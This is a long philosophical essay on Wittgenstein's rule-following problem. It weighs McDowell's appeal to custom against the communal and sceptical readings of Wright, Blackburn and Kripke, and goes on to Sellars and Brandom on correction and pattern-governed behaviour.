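Consider how the six people at the table would look if their settled verdicts had no standard to meet. They make similar sounds when they look at similar flowers, and they feel comfortable making them. The similarities aren't surprising, since they belong to one species and had much the same upbringing. If one of them makes a different sound, the others frown and he feels uneasy. McDowell calls this a picture of "the basic level", and he argues roughly as follows:

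1. A sound means something only if some uses of it would be correct and others incorrect.
2. If the community's settled verdicts have no standard to meet, then at the basic level there are only sounds, feelings and their causes, and nothing is correct or incorrect.
3. So at the basic level nobody calls anything yellow. People only make noises.
4. What really goes on when people speak is what goes on at the basic level.
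5. When people correct a speaker who is out of step, that too consists, at the basic level, of sounds and feelings.
6. So communal correction can explain why people think they are subject to norms, but it gives them only the illusion of norms, and with it the illusion of meaning anything.
7. People do mean things. So the basic level of language isn't like this.

The feelings include a conviction of saying the right thing, but that conviction doesn't supply the standard that the sounds lack. *The Individual Strikes Back* (Blackburn, 1984) discusses an example from §237 of the *Investigations*, in which a man runs one leg of a pair of dividers along a line with great concentration. The other leg traces a second line, and he keeps altering the gap between the legs in a way that seems random. He may be convinced that a rule takes him from the first line to the second, but his conviction doesn't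 make it so, and it still wouldn't if five friends shared it.

Wright can't accept the sixth step and say that norms are a useful illusion. An illusion requires a false belief, and only a thought with content can be true or false. If nothing people say or think has content, they can't be mistaken about whether it does. Wright also doesn't want this outcome, because he hopes that correction by others will preserve some of the commitment we ordinarily find in meaning.

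Like McDowell, *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* rejects communal readings, on which a community's inclinations determine what is correct in a new case.

### Wooden speakers

The fifth step matters more than it seems to, because a defender of Wright will say that a crowd has something a single speaker lacks. Blackburn attacked this idea in a 1981 essay, *Rule-Following and Moral Realism*, in a passage that McDowell quotes. He describes a "wooden picture" of language, in which the only facts are that people use words in certain situations, perhaps with a feeling of "that fits". He thinks Wittgenstein must have taken publicity, the fact that others do the same, to be the magic ingredient that turns this picture into one of people making judgements. Blackburn can't see how it would, since a lot of wooden persons who tend to make noises is "just more of whatever one of them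 is". McDowell largely agrees, but thinks the complaint applies to Wright and similar readers of Wittgenstein, not to Wittgenstein himself.

The complaint is too quick as it stands, because a larger number sometimes does make a difference. Several people can form a queue, outvote somebody or sing in harmony, which one person can't do alone. Blackburn's later essay considers the best case of this kind, an orchestra with no scores and no memory of earlier performances. A player on her own can't play well or badly, because no melody is better for her than any other. But if most of the others are playing notes from the chord of C major and she plays a C sharp, she is wrong by the orchestra's standards, and they can turn on her.

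In the orchestra, playing correctly consists in fitting in with the others, but a judgement can be correct even if nobody else agrees with it. Blackburn points out that if everybody else suddenly began to say that 57 + 68 is 5, he would still be right to say that it is 125. Daffodils, too, are yellow whatever the rest of the world says. Otherwise every judgement about daffodils would be partly a judgement about the community. The members of a crowd of wooden speakers can agree with one another, which one speaker alone can't do, but agreement is the same wrong standard that the bystanders offered when they approved of the flower.

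### Could norms arise from a level without them?

A defender of Wright should not deny the first step, which nearly everyone accepts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. McDowell's argument does not need the stronger and disputed normativity thesis that meaning also determines how people ought to speak.

The second step looks more vulnerable. Perhaps the community's own responses in good conditions provide a standard for its verdicts. Philosophers who call colours response-dependent say something like this. They link being yellow to the responses of suitable observers in suitable conditions, and *Wittgenstein, Grammar and Response-Dependence* notes that in practice people discount responses given in unsuitable ones. The proposal handles the lamp case well, but Wright's "securable" assent already did. Its defenders also have to explain why the responses given in good light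 count as responses to the flower's being yellow, and not just as sounds that people agree in making. If they are only sounds, requiring good light does not take the proposal beyond the norm-free level.

He would do better to deny the fourth step, which says that what really happens when people speak is what happens at the basic level. No single water molecule is liquid, and we can describe each molecule without using the word "liquid", but nobody concludes that the liquidity of water is an illusion. Similarly, a list of sounds and feelings may leave out correctness even though those sounds and feelings give rise to it when suitably arranged.

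McDowell says less than one might expect to rule out that norms arise from something that contains none. He writes that it is "problematic" whether anyone can stop the picture of the basic level from seeming to contain the real truth, and later that the picture "irresistibly claims primacy". It may well strike people who have accepted it that way, but that doesn't prove they are right. He considers the whole argument "fully cogent", while admitting that it is unlikely to convince anyone without an account of where Wright's approach goes wrong. The argument does show that nobody will find norms by searching a norm-free level for them, and the example of the flower that the bystanders approved of shows that correctness doesn't consist in agreement. Neither result rules out that norms arise from such a level.

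The defender can take this way out only by giving up Wright's 1980 claim that correctness always depends on ratification, which caused most of the problems. He can still hold that a community's practice makes "yellow" mean yellow, and that the colour of the flower then makes a particular remark correct or incorrect. On that account the community has a standard to meet whenever it pronounces on a flower, and the flower on the uninhabited island was yellow. McDowell compares Wright's claim with behaviourism, citing a remark of Wittgenstein's about doctrines that deny the existence of something in order to escape a confusion. Behaviourists were right to reject the idea of a mind hidden behind behaviour, but they went on to reject the mind itself. McDowell thinks Wright made a similar mistake by rejecting standards that hold whatever people come to accept, along with the idea of rules that apply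 themselves, which he was right to reject. McDowell wants to keep those standards and place them in a shared custom.

Blackburn develops one account of how norms might arise from a level without them, a version of what he calls projectivism, which he finds in David Hume's moral philosophy. People have reactions and habits, and they express them by talking as if the world contained corresponding facts, such as the fact that a murder was wicked. Blackburn holds that this way of talking need not be a mistake. Applied to rules, projectivism means that calling the woman's remark correct expresses an attitude towards her rather than reporting a further fact about her sounds and feelings. The attitude is to treat her as someone who makes judgements and can get them wrong. A community that never took up this attitude would hear only patterns of noise in its own conversation.

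He finds two difficulties in it himself. First, seeing someone as following a rule is harder to understand than seeing something as a duck, because we can already know what ducks are, whereas what it is to follow a rule was the thing to be explained. Second, a person can take up the attitude on her own, by treating her past remarks as judgements, some of them mistaken, just as the community treats its members' remarks. If the attitude is enough for norms, she can have them without anyone else, which Wright's argument began by denying.

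McDowell grants that the notion of following a rule would have no application if people's behaviour were disordered enough, for example if everyone's reactions to colours changed at random from hour to hour. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had implied that, for Wittgenstein, facts about rules supervene on norm-free facts, so two communities couldn't follow different rules without also differing in their behaviour, their feelings or the causes of them. McDowell allows that this may be acceptable on some reading. He objects to reading it to mean that, if people's reactions stopped agreeing next year, it would follow that they hadn't understood one another this year.

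Even if norms depend on norm-free facts, they can't depend only on agreement up to now. Blackburn imagines people who learned their words from the same samples but took the samples differently, and who have agreed so far only because the cases that would divide them haven't come up. The six at the table may be like this. Five of them might mean yellow by "yellow" while the sixth means "yellow, or white and picked after next June", and all six would have made the same sounds with the same feelings up to now. Someone who thinks their standard arises from sounds and feelings has to say what else about the six makes them all mean yellow.

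## How could a shared custom make an unthinking reaction correct or incorrect?

The woman who says "yellow" reacts blindly, yet she seems to be following a rule, which she can get wrong. McDowell says that one act can be both a blind reaction and a case of following a rule if it belongs to a custom. He takes this answer from §198 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein asks what a signpost has to do with a walker's actions.

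Wittgenstein suggests that somebody trained the walker to react to the sign in a particular way, and now she does. An objector says this explains only how people came to go by signposts, not what going by one is. Wittgenstein replies that he has also indicated that a person goes by a signpost only to the extent that people use signposts regularly, as "a custom".

A custom in this sense is more than a regularity. Moths regularly gather round lamps, but a moth that flies off into the dark hasn't made a mistake. People put up signposts to show strangers the way, rely on them, and report them when a gale turns them round. Where they do this, a walker who wants to follow a sign but heads away from the village it points to has made a mistake, however natural her choice felt. If a gale has turned the sign, a walker who goes where it points has still followed it correctly, even if she ends up in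 the wrong place. Neither walker has to think about signposts for her reaction to be correct or incorrect, just as a chess player in a very fast game doesn't have to think about the rules for her moves to be legal or illegal.

A custom isn't enough, though. Suppose the walker has used biscuits to train her dog to turn whichever way a signpost points. The dog lives among people who use signposts, one of them trained it, and it may turn the right way more reliably than she does. It still seems wrong to say that the dog is going by the signpost. McDowell can agree, because in a later essay, which Marie McGinn quotes in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, he says that people can learn what to do from a signpost only if they have been initiated into the practice.

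Because of her initiation, the walker can follow a signpost of an unfamiliar shape, put up one of her own, ignore one because she prefers the longer route, or suspect that the wind has turned one, while the dog can only turn at a signpost. These abilities are part of what a custom adds to simple training, such as rewarding a parrot with seeds. But each of them already involves understanding what signposts are for, so listing them describes the result of initiation without explaining how anyone acquires that understanding.

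The custom isn't the walker's justification either. If someone asks why she goes towards the fingertip and not the wrist, she will probably have nothing to say. If she answered that most people go that way, she would be like the man who brought the flower that the bystanders approved of. Wittgenstein says in §289 that using a word without a justification isn't using it without right, and this applies to her. He makes much the same remark in the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, in a passage Wright quotes, about a game in which players have to bring "the same" thing again. He says he doesn't use the agreement of human beings to affirm identity, and when asked what criterion he uses instead, he answers, "None at all."

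Someone can have the right to cross a farmer's field on a public footpath without knowing which law gives it to her. A solicitor could look up that law, but at bedrock nobody has anything to look up. McDowell therefore has to explain how a custom can give speakers a right that none of them can justify.

### Hearing what people mean

McDowell admits that the appeal to custom is only a programme until he explains how a shared practice avoids both dangers. He tries to carry it out in §§11 and 12 of his paper, starting with what it is to share a language. On the view he rejects, a linguistic community is a collection of people whose outward behaviour matches. Each presents the others with the same sounds and movements she would present to any stranger, and a listener has to get from those to what she means. If he does this by interpreting the sounds, the regress begins again.

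McDowell thinks that people who share a language can hear something in one another's speech that outsiders can't. An English speaker who overhears "the soup is cold" at the next table hears what was said about the soup, and would find it hard to hear only noise. A diner who knows no English hears only noise, although the same sound waves reach him. On McDowell's account, learning English changed what the first listener can hear, rather than teaching her to quickly decode the noise that the other diner hears, so she has no intermediate sign to interpret.

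Her brain may do a great deal of processing on the sound waves, but she doesn't replace the expression she hears with another one. She can still be wrong about what someone means. If the visitor with the misprinted phrasebook calls a flower "yellow", she will seem to hear him say that it is yellow, when he means that it is white. The mistake shows how much McDowell's account depends on the custom. She usually hears what English speakers mean because they and she use the words in the same way. Hearing meaning therefore explains how speakers know what others mean without interpreting them, but it presupposes that the words already have a meaning.

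McDowell doesn't think he has to derive that meaning from anything more basic. In the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein says that the difficulty isn't to dig down to the ground but "to recognize the ground that lies before us as ground". McDowell takes this to mean that nobody can dig down to a level where ideas such as following the rule no longer apply. When Wittgenstein's spade is turned, he has run out of justifications, but he is still following the rule. McDowell denies that even an accurate record of the sounds people make describes what speaking really consists in.

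This also lets McDowell answer Wright's 1980 claim that the community has no standard to meet. Whether a community is right to call a flower yellow depends on whether the flower is yellow. The answer sounds too easy, and it doesn't explain how "yellow" came to stand for a colour, but McDowell is using the word as its speakers do, to talk about flowers and not about what people agree to call them. Wittgenstein draws the same distinction in §241 when someone accuses him of letting human agreement decide what is true and false. He replies that what people *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use.

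### One person's practice

If a practice makes a blind reaction more than a mere reaction, why must several people share that practice? Blackburn accepts that practices anchor rules, but he thinks that Wittgenstein's conclusion in §202, that nobody can obey a rule "privately", hasn't been justified by that stage of the book.

He compares the members of a community with the successive stages of one person's life. Kripke's sceptic can raise the same doubt about both. If members of a community may answer it simply by regarding one another as following the same rule, a single person may answer it by regarding her earlier self as following the rule she follows now.

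Blackburn also discusses a case he credits to the British philosopher Michael Dummett. A man who has lived alone on an island since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. He can do it on demand, so he isn't turning the faces at random. Perhaps he needs rough diagrams that he has scratched to help him. It seems natural to say that he follows rules for solving the cube.

Kripke responds that when we say the man on the island follows a rule, we take him into our community and apply our criteria to him. Blackburn grants that we use our own criteria, but replies that we also use them when we judge that there is a tree on the island. The tree would have been there whatever any community thought, and he argues that the same is true of the man's technique.

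McDowell could reply that understanding needn't be interpretation because people who share a language can hear what others mean, which takes at least two people. This explains why understanding someone else requires a shared language, but it doesn't show that the man on the island must interpret his own diagrams. When he sees on Tuesday an arrow that he scratched on Monday, he may turn the top face at once, without substituting anything for the arrow. If this kind of immediate understanding stops the regress between two people, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also stop it when one man reads his own signs. Wittgenstein says in §199 that there can't have been only one occasion on which someone obeyed a rule, but the man meets this condition because he has solved his cube hundreds of times.

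*The Epistemology of Self knowledge and the Presuppositions of Rule following* also criticises community views. It argues that if people were repeatedly wrong about their own intentions, we would have reason to doubt that they had any. It concludes that following rules requires some knowledge of one's own mind, and that one of the most popular arguments for community views overlooks this. If so, the man's awareness of what he is trying to do with the cube is part of what makes it true that he is trying to do it, rather than just a feeling that accompanies his movements.

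The cube is a rather favourable case for Blackburn, however, because a solved cube has one colour on each side, so the man can see when he has failed. A lone speaker who invents a name for a flower has no such test of whether he is using the name as he did last week. Blackburn does consider a case of this kind, in which someone keeps a diary of a private sensation and watches for it to recur. He argues only that nothing Wittgenstein has said up to §202 shows that keeping the diary isn't a practice. Wittgenstein's further arguments about private sensations may rule out the diary, but McDowell's appeal to custom rules out neither the diary nor the man with the cube. It shows how a shared practice could be enough for following rules, but leaves open whether one is necessary.

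### Coming in from outside

Every speaker starts outside the custom. A baby hears her parents' words much as the foreign diner hears "the soup is cold", except that the diner already has a language of his own. Her parents can't explain their first words to her, because she would need to know some words already to understand the explanation. The *Investigations* opens with St Augustine's account of how he learned to speak. In §32 Wittgenstein criticises Augustine for describing the child as if it had arrived in a strange country and "already had a language, only not this one".

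So the parents have to train the child. They point, repeat themselves, smile when she says "yellow" at a lemon and shake their heads when she says it at a lime. At first these are just sounds and faces to her, but some years later she hears what people mean. This process seems to start with behaviour and feelings and end with norms, which is awkward for a philosopher who says that nobody can explain norms in terms of anything more basic.

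McDowell could reply that norms guide the parents from the start. They treat the child's noises as attempts at words long before she makes any real attempts, and they correct her because "yellow" is the wrong word for a lime. He could add that she needn't enter the custom at a particular moment, just as Wittgenstein's pupil has no first word that he really reads. In *On Certainty*, a collection of his last notes, Wittgenstein writes that "light dawns gradually over the whole." McDowell can also accept any causal explanation psychologists give of how she learned, provided they don't present it as an account of what her understanding consists in.

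These replies make the child's progress less mysterious, but they don't remove the difficulty. No particular hair makes a boy's chin bearded, yet we know what a beard consists of. McDowell doesn't say what understanding consists of, because he thinks it is a mistake to demand such an account. Ginsborg tries to fill the gap by arguing that a child's response can fit what went before even when the child has no rule yet.

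### Is the refusal justified?

Philosophers call this attitude quietism, roughly the view that philosophy should clear up the confusions behind a question rather than answer it with a theory. Wittgenstein's appeal to custom can be criticised as merely a refusal to answer. A custom of going by signposts consists of people going by signposts, so the appeal tells us very little if we wanted an explanation of going by a signpost in other terms.

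Slavov, in *Lendo Mente e Mundo mcdowellianamente*, connects the 1984 paper with the therapy metaphors in McDowell's later book *Mind and World*. On a therapeutic reading, the circularity is not a defect, because the appeal to custom was never meant as a theory. We ask what could enable a painted board to guide a walker because we have first imagined the board apart from its use. McDowell wants us to stop imagining it that way, and then the board doesn't need anything added to it.

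The signpost example should help someone who couldn't see how an unthinking reaction could be open to correction at all, since a walker plainly can misread a signpost without having consulted an interpretation. It is unlikely to help someone who wanted to know what makes ours a custom of adding rather than quadding, because McDowell simply describes people as adding. He may well be entitled to that description, but Kripke's sceptic was asking what entitles anyone to it.

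McGinn thinks McDowell still says too much, because she reads him as defending a commonsense picture on which understanding "add 2" is a definite state that settles which numbers it will be correct to write. McDowell considers this picture harmless as long as we remember that people need training before they can be in such a state. For McGinn, the picture is one of the things people are tempted to say about understanding, and Wittgenstein calls such things the raw material of philosophy (§254).

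Her best evidence comes from the passage about the cube. If McDowell were right, a drawing of a cube would, for someone trained to use it, require one application and exclude the others. But Wittgenstein says in §139 that, although the drawing suggested a certain use, he was able to use it differently. In §140 he asks whether any picture forces a particular application on us. On McDowell's reading, he should answer that it does for people with the right training. Instead he says that only one application occurred to us. He allows in §141 that a picture and an application can clash, but he explains the clash by the way people in general apply the picture.

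McGinn reads the signpost similarly. Given the custom and the walker's training, turning right at the post is our criterion for saying that she went by it. We don't need to suppose that her training set up a new kind of connection between the post and her legs. McGinn suspects that McDowell does suppose this when he says that the signpost itself tells her where to go. On this reading, the ground that lies before us is our ordinary use of words such as "understand" and "obey". The philosopher's task is to describe that use in detail and resist adding a justification for it.

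These sections on the cube come nearly sixty sections before the one on customs, so McDowell can reply that Wittgenstein hadn't yet introduced custom, which makes the difference. That reply weakens McGinn's evidence but doesn't refute it. She is right that McDowell's phrase about the signpost "itself" brings back part of the idea of the super-rigid machine. But he could drop the phrase and keep his main claim, that a walker who shares this custom and heads the wrong way has gone against the signpost. McGinn accepts this claim, since she says that only certain results count as correct in calculating or measuring, and she distinguishes "25 × 25 = 625" from the statement that most people who do the sum get 625. Neither of them tries to derive correctness from behaviour that lacks it, and neither gives Kripke's sceptic the fact he asked for.

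### Wright's judgements without reasons

In *Rule-Following without Reasons*, Wright asks whether Wittgenstein had any good ground for his quietism. He starts from a dilemma. If what a rule requires depends on what people take it to require, correctness is just "marching in step". If it doesn't, we have no idea what determines the requirement or how anyone finds out what it is. Wittgenstein rejects both answers. He adds that there would be no requirements if people didn't widely agree in their judgements, but this is only a condition for having rules and doesn't explain what any rule requires. Wright wonders how Wittgenstein can "possibly have thought that this was enough", and then tries to show that it was.

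His argument turns on the word "blindly". It can't just mean "immediately", he says, because sighted people make immediate judgements about their surroundings all the time, and nobody would call those blind. To find a better meaning he looks at a case where a person does work out what a rule requires, which is castling in chess. Slightly simplified, the player's reasoning goes like this:

1. If my king and this rook haven't moved, the squares between them are empty, and no enemy piece attacks the king or those squares, I may castle.
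2. All of that is so.
3. Therefore I may castle.

Wright calls this the modus ponens model, after the form of argument that goes from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". The first line gives the rule and the second describes the board. Somebody who had never heard of castling could still see that the king hasn't moved and the squares are empty. So the player's judgement about the board doesn't depend on the rule, and the two together give her a reason for her move.

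Wright then tries the model on "red", and "yellow" works in the same way. The rule would have to be "If a thing is so-and-so, it is correct to call it 'yellow'", and the woman would first have to judge that the flower is so-and-so. If "so-and-so" meant "the colour of ripe lemons", she would still have to recognise that colour in the flower. A range of wavelengths might work for the light sensor, but she has never measured any. The only description that fits is "yellow". To apply the rule, then, she would already have to be able to judge that things are yellow, like Augustine's child, who can think before it has learned to speak. But the rule was supposed to explain that ability.

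Basic judgements such as "that is yellow" therefore can't rest on reasons of the kind the chess player has. Wright thinks this is what Wittgenstein meant by blindness. He compares the speaker with a blind man finding his way in a strange place, though he admits that the blind man would hesitate and she doesn't. In a basic case, he says, we aren't really guided by anything. We can still say that she knows the rule for "yellow", but this knowledge is simply her competence with the word, not something that explains it. So there is no separate set of facts about what the rule requires, and nobody has to explain what such facts consist in or how she keeps track of them, as the platonist tried and failed to do.

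The argument assumes that, for many concepts, having the concept consists in being able to use a word for it. Wright concedes that many philosophers of mind no longer feel bound to accept this. If they are right, and a child can think of things as yellow before she has the word, then the model fits her use of the word after all. But Wright points out in a note that she also had to apply the concept, and can't always have done that on the basis of a further concept. He adds that it isn't clear whether such thinking involves following rules at all. His conclusion that some judgements lack this kind of reason therefore holds without the assumption, though it may no longer be a conclusion about rules.

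It is less clear that Wright has settled the original question. If the woman consults no facts about what "yellow" requires, there is no puzzle about how she consults them. But Wright also began his paper with Kripke's question about which rule someone is following. Saying that her knowledge is her competence doesn't answer this, because we can still ask whether she is competent with "yellow" or with a word that will also cover white flowers picked after next June.

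### How far apart are they now?

Wright now reads Wittgenstein much as McDowell does on most of the issues that divided them over Wright's 1980 book. Both hold that a speaker making a basic judgement doesn't interpret anything. They also agree that there would be no rules without a great deal of agreement, but that a whole community can still agree and be wrong. And both think Wittgenstein was right, or at least had good reason, not to offer a theory of what the requirements of rules consist in.

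They reach this last conclusion for different reasons. McDowell thinks the demand for a theory comes from assuming that a sign can't guide anyone without an interpretation. Wright thinks it comes from treating every judgement as if it had the structure of the chess player's. As a result, they disagree about the walker and the woman. McDowell thinks the signpost really does guide the trained walker, and that the woman who has learned "yellow" has grasped a meaning that obliges her to use the word in some ways and not others. Wright thinks it is harmless to say she is obliged, as long as we don't mean that she grasps an instruction and then acts on it, because in the basic case she has no such instruction.

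A related disagreement concerns what reason she can give for her judgement. If asked why she thinks the flower is yellow, she would probably answer, "Because it looks yellow." Wright asks how the look gives her a reason. If she reasons that things with that look are generally yellow, her reasoning fits the modus ponens model again. The alternative is that her experience already presents the flower *as* yellow, so that she only has to accept what it presents. This is McDowell's view in *Mind and World* (1994). Wright thinks that anyone who wants experience to supply reasons for basic judgements has to adopt it, but he doubts that it can work. Critics have objected that it seems to leave out the experience of babies and animals. Wright also worries that experience would have to involve the concept of yellow before she made any judgement, as if the concept applied itself to the flower, which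 sounds like the platonism both of them reject.

McDowell can reply that only people brought up in the custom have such experiences, so the concept doesn't apply itself to just anyone's experiences. But that returns us to the question of how the child's training changed what she sees.

Wright avoids that problem, but he has a harder time explaining how the woman differs from the parrot, since neither acts on a reason. He insists that her judgement is still the act of a rational subject. Others can assess it as true or careless, and it can give her a reason to do something else, such as putting the flower in the blue vase. He also says that following a rule, even in basic cases, involves "a willingness to accept correction in the light of error", which the woman has and the parrot lacks. But this willingness can't be what makes her remark under the lamp an error, because the remark was wrong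 before anyone corrected it.

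## Can correction by other people create the standard?

The woman learned "yellow" from people who corrected her for years, and perhaps their corrections created the standard for using the word correctly. Suppose a two-year-old girl points at a white tulip in full daylight and says "yellow". Her father says "No, white", then picks a buttercup and says "This one's yellow." A week later she calls another white tulip white.

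Kripke, Sellars and Brandom each appeal to episodes like this one in their accounts of rules, and all three face the same difficulty. A shake of the head is just a movement, and people also shake their heads at rain without correcting it. To correct her, the father seems to need to take her word to be the wrong one, and it is hard to see how he could do that if the word had no standard yet.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

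Kripke grants the sceptic that no fact about a speaker makes her mean plus rather than quus. He then asks when people say that somebody means plus, and what use saying so is to them. He compares this to David Hume's treatment of causation. Hume could find nothing in a single collision of two billiard balls that forced the second ball to move, so he explained talk of causes by the regularities people observe and the expectations they form. Similarly, Kripke turns from the single speaker to the people around her.

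The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage about a man called Jones who is learning to add. According to the passage, other people may say that Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, even if he makes some mistakes. If he answers "115" to "68 + 57", he has probably forgotten to carry the one, and they can see that he is doing roughly what they do. But if he often gives answers as bizarre as "5", they will stop saying that he means addition. Jones may say that he means addition as soon as he feels confident that he can go on, though others can overrule him. These conditions involve only what people are inclined to answer and whether their answers agree.

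Saying such things is useful because people have to rely on one another. In the encyclopedia's example, when you buy five apples, it helps to know which grocers count as you do and which have quus-like habits.

In the garden, the girl has said "yellow" where her father is inclined to say "white", so he can't yet say that she means yellow by the word. After she has agreed with him about enough lemons, buttercups and tulips, he will say that she knows what "yellow" means. If she then calls a white tulip "yellow", he will look for an explanation, such as bad light or a joke. A remark that earlier counted against her having learned the word now counts as a slip in using it.

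Many critics think that Kripke has given up meaning altogether. If no fact makes it true that Jones means addition, then the sentence "Jones means addition" seems either to be false or not to state a fact. Suppose it is false. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that all moral judgements are false but that people do well to keep making them because they help us cooperate. Someone might say the same about judgements of meaning, and add a rule that we should say "Jones means addition" only when his answers agree with ours. However, as the encyclopedia points out, this view implies that nobody ever complies with a rule, so nobody could comply with that one.

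Most commentators think that Kripke intends the other option, on which we use "Jones means addition" to do something other than state a fact. Perhaps we use it to accept him among the people whose sums we trust. But a sentence used in this way can still be used correctly or incorrectly, and something has to settle which uses are correct. The encyclopedia illustrates this with "Let's write a fugue!", said by a man called Glenn. He seems to use the sentence correctly if he plans to write a fugue, but the condition might instead be that he plans a fugue before a certain date, or a novel from that date on. The sceptic will say that nothing about Glenn excludes the second condition, and will say the same about "Jones means addition". To answer him, we would need the kind of fact that Kripke has given up looking for. Blackburn's suggestion that calling a remark correct expresses an attitude faces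 the same difficulty, because the words that express the attitude also need a meaning.

Wilson reads Kripke differently, and thinks the sceptic has refuted only one picture of facts about meaning. On that picture, a speaker first singles out a property, such as being yellow, and then pairs her word with it, so that the property settles every later use in advance. Wilson keeps facts about meaning but holds that what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". When the girl first says "yellow", there may be no answer to whether she means yellow or pale, and it seems natural to say that the next few years settle it, though she will come across only finitely many tulips in that time. Alex Miller objects that Wilson's facts are also open to the sceptic's challenge, and Michael Kremer worries that the view may collapse into subjectivism.

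### Could everybody be wrong about 68 + 57?

A second complaint is that Kripke makes the community infallible, so that "5" would be the correct answer to "68 + 57" if everyone began to give it.

Kripke denies that correction by other people creates the standard. He warns readers not to take him to mean that the right answer is, by definition, the one nearly everybody would give. That would be a theory of what makes an answer right, and it would explain meaning by the dispositions of a group, though he has already rejected explaining it by the dispositions of one person. His conditions also allow someone to say later, after a second look, that everyone was wrong.

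This reply is stronger than the complaint implies, but it explains when people will *say* that everyone was wrong without explaining what would make them wrong. If everyone went on answering "5" for good, nobody would ever be in a position to say that they had all changed what they meant by "plus" or had all made the same mistake. In 1980, Wright held that a community's settled verdict has no standard to meet. Kripke doesn't assert this, but his conditions don't rule it out.

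Another difficulty is that whether two people agree depends on what they mean. The father says "white", the girl says "yellow", and he thinks they disagree. But if she had learned her words from the visitor's misprinted phrasebook, they would agree about the flower. Two different sounds conflict only if both speakers are using them to answer the same question in the same language. A sceptic who accepts "quus" can also invent "quagreement", a relation that holds between people's answers if they agree before next June or disagree afterwards.

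Kripke's best reply is that people simply treat some answers as agreeing with theirs and others as conflicting, and need no further ground for doing so. He is describing how they talk, so it is hardly a problem that he uses the word "agree". But the reply also limits what he can claim. He can tell us when the father will say that his daughter has learned the word or made a mistake, but not that the father's corrections gave the word a standard, because Kripke's conditions only concern what people are entitled to say.

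### Sellars and the bees

The father in the garden already knows what "yellow" means, and Sellars makes use of this. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) he starts from a regress of his own, which concerns how anyone could learn a first language:

1. Learning a language is learning to obey the rules for using its expressions.
2. To obey a rule, and not merely conform to it, the learner has to understand the rule.
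3. A rule for using "yellow" is a sentence about the word "yellow". The learner therefore needs another language in which to understand it, which philosophers call a metalanguage.
4. The metalanguage has rules too, so she needs a further language before she can learn that one.

Sellars accepts that a mature speaker understands rules and acts on them, but he argues that a learner who isn't yet doing this can still conform to the rules, and not just by accident. His example is the dance of the honeybee. A bee that has found clover returns to the hive and makes a series of turns and wiggles, and other bees then fly to the clover. It is no accident that each wiggle fits in with the rest, because bees inherit the wiring that produces the dance, and they have it because the dances of earlier bees helped their colonies find food. One can say that each wiggle occurs *because* it belongs to the pattern,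 although the bee doesn't represent the pattern to itself.

Sellars's 1974 paper *Meaning as Functional Classification*, quoted in Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, defines pattern-governed behaviour. Roughly, it is behaviour that shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce that pattern and weakened tendencies to depart from it, and not because anyone who behaves in this way intends to show the pattern. Adults shape children's behaviour as natural selection shapes the behaviour of bees. A father smiles when his daughter says "yellow" to a buttercup and shakes his head when she says it to a tulip, and after a while only the habits he likes are left. When she says "white" a week later, she says it because it fits the pattern, but only her father has the pattern in mind.

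The parrot's owner did much the same with her seeds, so Sellars's account so far fits the parrot as well as the child. But the child has much more to learn. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) summarises the three kinds of transition that Sellars thought a speaker must master: from seeing a cable car to saying "cable car", from hearing "Beware, cable car!" to getting off the tracks, and from one sentence to another, such as from "it has been raining" to "the streets are wet". The girl will learn to go from "it's white" to "it isn't yellow", and to bring back the right flower when asked. The parrot has learned only to squawk at what it sees, and it will never correct another parrot for using the wrong word for a tulip.

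### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Sellars also distinguishes rules of criticism, which say what ought to be, from rules of action, which say what someone ought to do. "A clock ought to strike twelve at noon" is a rule of criticism. Nobody is ordering the clock to do anything, since it can't act on an order, but if it strikes eleven it has gone wrong. "Its owner ought to have it mended" is a rule of action. Some rules of criticism apply to people. We ought to feel sympathy for a friend whose mother has died, though we can't simply decide to feel it. In both cases there is a right and a wrong way for things to be, whereas a lump of salt dissolves in water without there being anything it ought to do.

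In the garden, the rule of criticism is that children ought to respond to white things in daylight with "white", not "yellow". The girl can break it without knowing it exists. The rule of action applies to her father, who ought to bring her up to respond this way. He can act on this rule because he understands it. When she is older, she will understand both rules and may correct her own children.

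Janović and Babič reverse this and say that learners are trained to apply the rules as "ought to dos". This can't be right as an account of Sellars, because a two-year-old would have to understand a rule of action to act on it, and she would then need the metalanguage that Sellars was trying to do without.

Sellars's distinction helps with the problem that McDowell tried to solve by appealing to custom, because it shows how a blind reaction can be incorrect. When the girl said "yellow", she consulted nothing and disobeyed nobody, but her remark was still wrong, much as the clock is wrong when it strikes eleven at noon.

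The comparison raises a problem, because the clock's standard derives from people who want to know the time. The girl's first words seem to get their standard from her father in a similar way. He treats her remark as incorrect because he already knows the rule, so correction in this account presupposes a standard. Somebody taught the father, and somebody else taught his teachers, which leaves open how the first teachers got a rule to teach.

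Sellars can reasonably reply that there needn't have been any first teachers. Italian grew out of Latin, but no mother who spoke only Latin ever brought up a child who spoke only Italian. In the same way, people with definite rules may descend from people with vaguer ones, and those from animals that, like the bees, had only patterns. This solves the historical problem of how the series of teachers began, but the same question arises about every teacher in it. The present father also learned from a finite number of smiles and shakes of the head, which fit a rule for "yellow" and a rule for "yellow, or white and picked after next June" equally well. If his training left open which rule he has in mind, he can't pass on a definite rule to his daughter.

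Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what his moves and transitions are. Going from "it's white" to "it isn't yellow" could be only a habit of producing one sound after another, in which case it fits any number of rules. Or it could be an inference, in which case the girl must already understand both sentences.

### Brandom: treating as incorrect

Brandom takes from Sellars the idea that a sentence gets its content from the inferences people make with it. He also wants to explain what Sellars's trainers already have. In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that norms can't all be explicit rules, because each rule would need another to settle how to apply it.

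Norms also can't simply be regularities in what people do. Brandom calls the problem gerrymandering, because you can always draw the pattern so that it includes whatever someone does next. He writes that there is "simply no such thing as *the* pattern" in a stretch of past behaviour. He thinks dispositions don't help either, because if whatever the girl is disposed to say counts as right, she can never be disposed to say something wrong.

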